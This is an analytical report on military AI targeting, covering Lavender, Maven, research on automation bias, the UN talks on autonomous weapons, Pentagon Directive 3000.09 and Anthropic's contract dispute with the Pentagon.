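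In its 2024 statement in The Guardian, the military also responded to allegations about how it carried out strikes. It said that Hamas hides its fighters and equipment among civilians, that most of the munitions the military uses are precision-guided, and that aircraft computers calculate where to release the others. It said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

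Much of the IDF's account describes rules, whereas Abraham's sources described what officers did in the autumn of 2023. Both could be accurate if officers stopped following the rules, or if commanders relaxed them for junior targets. If, as the IDF says, a commander approves every strike after an individual assessment, then the commander is responsible in principle, and no one can blame a bad strike on the software alone.

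### What has become clearer since 2024

The military now confirms that both tools exist and that analysts use them to help find targets. Its claim that Lavender is only a database is harder to believe. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The officer said the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and had used the machine to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. The lecture didn't name Lavender, and the officer stressed that people made the final decisions. But ranking people by their resemblance to militants is hard to distinguish from trying to predict who is a militant.

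The claims about hasty approval have gained some support. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post investigation, reported a debate among senior Israeli officers over whether AI recommendations were getting enough scrutiny. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of that name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. One described clearing hundreds of strikes knowing that families were at home. This is considerably more testimony than in 2024, but it is again anonymous, comes through the same lead reporter and overlaps with articles already published.

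Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But nobody outside the military has tested Lavender, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The 10% error rate and the 20-second check therefore still depend on the officers' accounts.

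The pace of the bombing is much better documented. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the targets that politicians were demanding, and cites an Israeli newspaper's account of Prime Minister Netanyahu asking, two days into the war, why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. That account also suggests that the pressure to hit more targets came from people, who might have found ways to do so without AI.

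### How errors add up on a long list

If a share *e* of the *N* names on a list are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of wrong approvals is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). The table uses the reported peak of 37,000 names and assumes that reviewers approve every name they don't identify as a mistake. Abraham reported the 10% error rate. The 20% error rate and all the rates of human correction are invented. The 20% rate represents a list made with a lower threshold.

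| Share of wrong names that reviewers catch (invented) | Wrong approvals if 10% of names are wrong | Wrong approvals if 20% are wrong (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| 25% | 2,775 | 5,550 |
| 50% | 1,850 | 3,700 |
| 90% | 370 | 740 |

These are not estimates of deaths, because the army didn't bomb everyone on the list and a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill a whole family. The 10% figure also comes from one sample taken early in the war, when the threshold may have been different.

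Checking only that the target's voice is male can't catch men whom the software has marked by mistake. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to another man, such as a son or older brother, so this check would have missed most of them.

Such a check would appeal to an army under pressure because it saves time. At 20 seconds a name, ten officers working eight hours a day could review 37,000 names in under three days, compared with about 15 months at an hour a name.

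### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments give some idea of how many mistakes reviewers catch. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Access to correct information did not by itself make them check it.

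A later study, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), tested decisions closer to targeting in two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. Next, a robot gave advice, which was random, and they could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

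The images went by quickly, so participants had good reason to be unsure and may have been sensible to consider a second opinion. They also weren't soldiers. But they deferred to an adviser without any evidence that it was reliable, whereas Israeli officers had reportedly been told that their AI system was right 90% of the time.

Professional training helps, though less than one might hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. If reviewers of a target list caught mistakes at the rate of the least experienced radiologists, 2,960 of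 the 3,700 wrong names in the example would get through. Reading a scan is very different from reviewing a target list, so the study shows only that a low rate of correction is plausible even among trained people.

Knowing something about AI doesn't reliably stop people from trusting it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore leave officers with just enough knowledge to trust the machine more than they should.

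### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States has a much broader system of this kind, Project Maven. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage, and it grew into a system for targeting and managing battles (Al-Monitor, 2026). The data company Palantir builds its main software, the Maven Smart System.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one for analysts to check. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The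 user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Maven also includes language models, which can answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. So far these have been versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which is now in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it now has about 80,000, but only by extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line. NATO bought a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

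CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but the evidence CSIS gives is about speed, and it cites no error rates. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This also meant that far fewer people were there to notice a mistake.

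The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. US Central Command had counted more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said Maven helped to identify the top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds but humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to RTÉ.

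Officials have therefore confirmed that AI played a part in choosing targets, but much less is known about how large that part was. Chatham House wrote in March that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven in Iran. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* treats Claude's role as something journalists have reported, not as established fact. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them long before the war.

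The worst known strike of the campaign came on its first day, when a bomb or missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. According to Klare, US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't show that Maven recommended the school as a target. Outdated information about a building can lead to such a strike whether or not software put the building on a list.

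### When approval is a real check

How long a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. When Maven draws a box around a tank in a clear image, a trained analyst may need only a few seconds to confirm that it is a tank. Checking whether a man belongs to an armed group takes longer, because his voice and appearance can't establish it. The reviewer would have to look at the evidence behind the score, and preferably at some evidence that the software did not use. The IDF's rules require an independent examination of this kind, but Abraham's sources say it was no longer done for junior targets.

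Reviewers must also be free to reject targets. B. told Abraham that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets, and an officer who rejected names under that pressure would have created a problem for everyone else. Being accountable for accuracy may counteract this pressure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than others.

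Some officers defended the quick approvals. One argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving or exhausted people do make terrible decisions, and without a comparable error rate for human analysts, nobody can say that Lavender was worse.

The comparison should also account for the number of people listed, because software makes the list longer. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, officers investigated a few dozen senior commanders one by one. If they had wrongly identified 20% of 50 people (both figures are invented), the list would have had ten wrong names. With half that error rate, Lavender could still put 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

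There is also a legal objection, because IHL requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, as Stop Killer Robots points out. An officer who knows that 90% of a list is correct still doesn't know which names are wrong. Commanders always act with some uncertainty, and the law doesn't set a required percentage of certainty, so a high score might reasonably count as one piece of evidence among several. It is much harder to defend as the only evidence, and the IDF's own rules forbid using it that way.

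Armies could test whether their reviewers are checking recommendations by adding names they know to be wrong to a list during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. They could also publish how often reviewers reject real recommendations. If reviewers almost never do, either the software is nearly perfect or the reviewers are checking very little. Neither the IDF's account of Lavender nor CSIS's description of Maven includes such a figure.

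## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, are in separate agreements called protocols. Many governments want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

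### How the talks work

The convention's 128 parties include all the major military powers, which the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls an important difference from some other weapons treaties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This gives powerful states a reason to stay in the talks, but it also lets them veto anything they dislike.

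A group of governmental experts, which the parties set up in 2016, does the detailed work. In 2023 the parties asked it to write a "set of elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. Under its mandate (United Nations, 2025), the group also had to adopt its report by consensus.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept a working draft called the rolling text. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, after in den Bosch proposed stopping the clock to give them time, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The report isn't binding, but it is the first detailed text on these weapons that the United States, Russia and China have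 all accepted.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person sets its target parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys a vehicle and nobody dies.

Delegates argued for years over the three verbs. They dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, as Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Sari wanted it removed because people always do some of the identifying, for example by deciding what a hostile radar signal looks like. A government could use that small human contribution to argue that its weapon falls outside the definition.

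In the United Nations transcript of the last day's session, in den Bosch explains that the final wording covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. Taken literally, this would include a Patriot battery even when its crew has put it in semi-automatic mode. Being covered would not by itself mean being banned, because the text prohibits only certain kinds and uses of the weapons it covers.

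A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked the specific target or group of targets themselves. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation they have identified. The definition covers a weapon if the planners choose only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects belong to it. So a missile sent after one column of tanks would probably be outside the definition, and a drone sent to attack any tank in a valley would be inside it.

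### Bans, limits and duties

Most of the bans in the December draft restate international humanitarian law (IHL). They would bar states from using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with IHL, and from directing any LAWS at civilians or civilian objects.

A further ban applies if users can't anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as IHL requires. A commander would need a good idea of what the weapon might hit and a way to limit the damage. This could rule out using an otherwise legal weapon in a particular place. For example, a drone that reliably finds tanks in open desert might be illegal to use in a town where nobody has tested it.

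The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it. A human in a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. With such limits, a weapon that can search one field for ten minutes and fire once has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one that patrols for a week.

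The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it goes. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself. It should stay within a set perimeter and attack only military objects.

Under the draft, states should review whether a weapon is legal and test it in realistic simulations before deploying it, and repeat the review after any change that significantly affects its targeting. They should also take steps against biased data and automation bias. These measures are sensible, but each government would carry out its own reviews and the draft only encourages governments to share their practices, so outsiders would have no way of knowing whether a review had been thorough.

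The section on accountability has the same weakness. States and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must also have effective internal ways to investigate possible violations. The US Army's inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns would probably have met that standard, though the reports are still classified.

### What the group removed

Several of these provisions were later removed. The restriction to military objects was in the December draft but had gone by July 2026, as the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes. The paper is by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, quotes Belgium's warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

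On 3 September, in den Bosch dropped a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer lethal autonomous weapons systems that couldn't comply with international humanitarian law. According to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already had. Switzerland said the remaining text was the minimum it could build on and that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

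More cuts followed the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. According to Human Rights Watch, the cuts removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to systems being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The text also now covers only international humanitarian law, rather than international law as a whole. That leaves out human rights law, which would govern police use of the same drone.

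The final report omits the four words about predictability, traceability and related qualities, which the group had added between the December draft and June. In this respect it is weaker than the summer drafts but no weaker than the December one. The words would still have been useful. Investigators can reconstruct a traceable weapon's decisions afterwards, and in Zaporizhzhia they could read the Russian code only because nobody had encrypted it.

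According to the Post, the two delegations also removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This is the most striking of the reported deletions and the hardest to interpret, because the December draft did not state that requirement explicitly. It required more generally that a human assess legal obligations. If delegates later added a duty to review every target, it would have forbidden most of the weapons the text was supposed to regulate. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, so a requirement of this kind probably was removed, but it may have been less sweeping than the description suggests.

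Human Rights Watch still considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. The report keeps the definition, the requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law. In den Bosch told the states the following week that the report also specifies how people exercise control, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

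### Testing the text on the Zaporizhzhia drone

The Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is a useful test case, assuming it chose its own target, as Ukrainian officials believe. The table applies the December draft to this case. The draft was stricter about the choice of targets than the final report was.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | The Zaporizhzhia drone | Does existing law require it? |
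|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilian objects | Broken, unless the station had a military use | Yes |
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | Doubtful | Yes |
| Limits on target types, time, area and number of attacks | Apparently met | Not in this form |
| Timely deactivation, or a way to destroy or disable itself | No link to recall it; other mechanisms unknown | Not in this form |
| Attacks on military objects only | Broken | No, an object with a military use can also be a target |
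| Legal review and realistic testing | Unknown | Partly |

The clearest breach is attacking a civilian object, which is already illegal whether or not the weapon is autonomous. The drone complies surprisingly well with the limits that the experts spent years drafting. Its operators gave it one place to go and certain kinds of object to look for, and it could explode only once. Even a drone without a radio link could meet the deactivation requirement by disabling itself if it found no target. A weapon can therefore satisfy most of the rules on human control while attacking a civilian target exactly as its operators intend.

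It is harder to say whether the operators could anticipate and limit the drone's effects. One collision with an apartment building doesn't prove that a weapon is unpredictable, since piloted drones hit buildings too. But if Russia was using these flights to find the system's mistakes, as the city's air defence commander thought, the operators were sending a drone over a city without knowing how well it could avoid buildings. That would be hard to reconcile with a duty to anticipate its effects.

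Russia could also argue that the drone was not a LAWS because its operators had chosen the petrol station, making the tanks there a "specific group of targets" that people had picked. Ukraine could answer that the operators had picked only a class of object and that the software decided what belonged to it. In den Bosch's explanation favours Ukraine, but the dispute shows that whether a weapon counts as a LAWS may depend heavily on what an operator typed in before launch.

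The lost restriction to military objects would have made more difference than any other provision. If Russia could show that the station was fuelling army trucks, the station might be a lawful target because of its use, although Russia would still have to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The ICRC's version of the restriction would have forbidden the attack anyway, because it allows autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

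### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC proposes this limit because an object's use can change. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that recognises the bus can't detect whether it is currently carrying soldiers or civilians. A tank, by contrast, is very unlikely to have become a civilian vehicle since the operator launched the weapon.

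The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any LAWS designed or used in such a way that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers it, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording comes almost directly from the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking IHL. The software would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and recognise soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

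This ban would have covered Ukraine's reported test near Chasiv Yar, in which drones attacked whatever they found. It probably wouldn't have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software was apparently searching for propane tanks. Both ICRC proposals are therefore needed, because a weapon can kill people even if it doesn't search for them.

### Who has to check the target

IHL requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the target is lawful, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one assessed.

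People can't finish the last task, confirming the target, before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that detects radar signals. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store the radars' signals in the weapon and set how close a match must be. Only the Harpy can confirm that a particular signal matches, and it breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent.

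The ICRC holds that humans can't delegate any legal determination to a machine. According to Sari, users would then have to be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, even though there is no specific target to assess at that point. If a machine could never perform any part of the legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't claim.

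This is a good objection to an absolute rule, but a weaker one to the ICRC's practical proposals. A commander can be fairly confident about every possible strike when sending a Harpy over a stretch of front with no civilian radars, but not when sending a weapon to search a city for suspicious vehicles. Limits on place, time and target type make the ICRC's assessment possible.

Sari also describes three ways a designer could handle checks that can only happen after launch. The weapon could refer them to a human, which slows it down and may be impossible under jamming. It could make the judgement itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off any strike that requires a judgement it can't make. This is the most realistic option, though armies may dislike it because the weapon would have to abandon many attacks.

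### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. Software doesn't panic or want revenge, and it doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life. Engineers can also build in restraints that will work every time, and the Harpy's ability to break off an attack is a small example.

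This argument has some merit, and comparing autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier would be a mistake. But the argument is about what machines could do if their makers chose to build them that way. According to the manufacturer, the drones at Chasiv Yar attacked everything they detected. Nobody has published a comparison of how often autonomous weapons and soldiers hit the wrong target under similar conditions, so it isn't known whether current systems are better or worse.

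Even with a good average error rate, an autonomous weapon's mistakes would be hard to predict. If a detector confuses a type of tractor with a type of launcher, every drone running the same software will repeat the error until someone notices, whereas when one soldier mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the next may not. A commander can plan around a known error rate only if conditions resemble those in which it was measured, and an enemy will try to change those conditions.

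The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Stop Killer Robots argues that no algorithm can recognise a person as a human being or understand what it means to end a life, and that only a human decision can morally justify a killing. One can reply that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and that the soldier who fires it may know little about the people it hits. This reply is strong against a general ban but weaker where software picks out individual people to kill, because no human has considered whether that particular person should die. The dignity argument therefore supports the ICRC's ban on targeting people much better than it supports a ban on weapons that attack radars.

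Opponents also worry that nobody will be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one.

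Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with the attack itself. That would work for someone who knowingly sent a drone to a civilian petrol station. It would be much harder if a commander chose a lawful type of target, followed the training and launched a weapon that then mistook a school bus for an armoured vehicle. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and this commander had neither. The state would still be responsible under international law and could owe compensation, so the gap is in criminal liability.

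In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the rule that responsibility can't pass to a machine. The rule prevents a general from blaming the software, but it doesn't create a crime to charge the general with. A treaty would do more if it also required states to punish anyone who used an autonomous weapon outside its tested limits. A prosecutor could prove such use much more easily than what a commander foresaw.

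On balance, the case for banning autonomous weapons that target people is strong, because these weapons have the hardest task and their mistakes do the most harm. A ban on all autonomous weapons is much harder to justify, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and banning automatic defences against it would lead to deaths without protecting civilians.

### What governments want

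The United States prefers voluntary norms and national guidelines to a treaty. The Pentagon has its own directive on human judgement in the use of force. At an earlier session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation objected that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a new term that IHL doesn't require and that states interpret differently. The delegation wanted the group to spell out existing duties instead. The phrase is vague, though the measures in the December draft were meant to clarify it.

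Two diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters that, before the September session, the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the text. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States wanted an agreement.

Russia maintains that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. Under that approach, Russia could decide that selecting a petrol station as the target before launch is sufficient human control.

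Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the September consensus with a long list of conditions. Its delegate said that the word "must" in the report only reflects duties that a state already has, and that human control doesn't mean constant direct control. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

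China's position has been less clear. It welcomed the September report and said it supported further development of rules within the convention, but didn't say they should be binding. Yet CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that China, the United States, Russia and Israel all refused to sign a declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment doesn't cover drones.

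### The decision of 21 November 2026

The parties met in Geneva in November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where they could have opened treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

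That majority was not enough because the talks require consensus. Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. On 21 November the parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group finishes drafting.

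Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, said governments were only putting the problem off for two years.

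The new mandate improves on the last one because the group will now draft an instrument, not just its possible elements. Leaving the instrument's legal force undecided also keeps the United States and Russia in the talks. But it gives them little reason to accept strict wording, because any rule they agree to might later become binding. They can also weaken the text for two years and then refuse to make it a treaty.

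Governments that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so one state can't block it. Stop Killer Robots reported that a 2025 General Assembly resolution urged the CCW's members to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The countries behind the 1997 mine treaty went outside the CCW after its talks had produced only partial restrictions, and wrote a complete ban without the major military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it would not bind Russia unless Russia chose to join.

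## United States weapons policy and the dispute with Anthropic

With no treaty in force, the main limits on American autonomous weapons are those the Pentagon has set for itself in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a further limit in its military contracts, and the government responded by excluding the company's Claude models from defence work.

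### What the directive requires

The current version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. As in the Geneva text, a class of targets, such as a model of tank, is not a specific group.

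The directive requires weapons of both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the latest revision missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities. It also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An officer could argue that choosing the area, the time and the type of target was enough judgment, even though the software would then choose whom to attack.

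The wording is deliberately vague because a fixed rule strict enough for a drone that hunts trucks would make a ship's defences against missiles unusable. The directive leaves senior officials to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

Three senior defense officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before its formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Pentagon's head of research for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. At the second, they look at tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, and check that engineers can reprogram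 it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially.

The testing requirements apply even to weapons that skip the senior review. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. If engineers change the software, the military must check that the safety features still work. The directive requires unintended attacks to be kept to "acceptable levels", not the lowest possible level. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fired would have the lowest level, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

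The table shows how the directive would treat several kinds of system if US forces used them.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No |
| Drone with last-mile guidance, whose pilot marks the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any propane tank | Autonomous | Yes |
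| Software such as Maven that recommends targets | Probably outside, because it isn't itself a weapon | No |
| Landmine | Outside | No |

The exemption for supervised defences covers the mode a Patriot system was in when it shot down a US Navy jet in 2003. A design review might not have caught the confusion over modes that led to the launch. The directive's training requirements, which also apply to exempt weapons, address that confusion better.

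### What the directive leaves open

The directive doesn't ban any class of weapon, even weapons that target people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has enacted a section on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or law enforcement and border control.

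Under the directive, weapons that use AI must be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But a congressional watchdog found that, according to officials, the Pentagon's weapons and other AI projects don't always follow its AI guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026).

The executive can also rewrite the directive. The 2023 text was still current on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a hasty rewrite could put troops and allies at risk. He asked how Hegseth would reduce the danger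 if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment.

The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Some revision would be reasonable. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

Hegseth is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to get drones into service faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The officials who review autonomous weapons will probably then have more weapons to approve and less time for each.

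### The terms Anthropic wanted to keep

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

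On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

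Hegseth's remark suggests that other suppliers accepted the clause, as the January order would have required. Neither the remark nor the order shows the exact wording any supplier signed, or whether any supplier negotiated its own safeguards.

Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability. On surveillance, Amodei objected to the word "lawful" because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,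 and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

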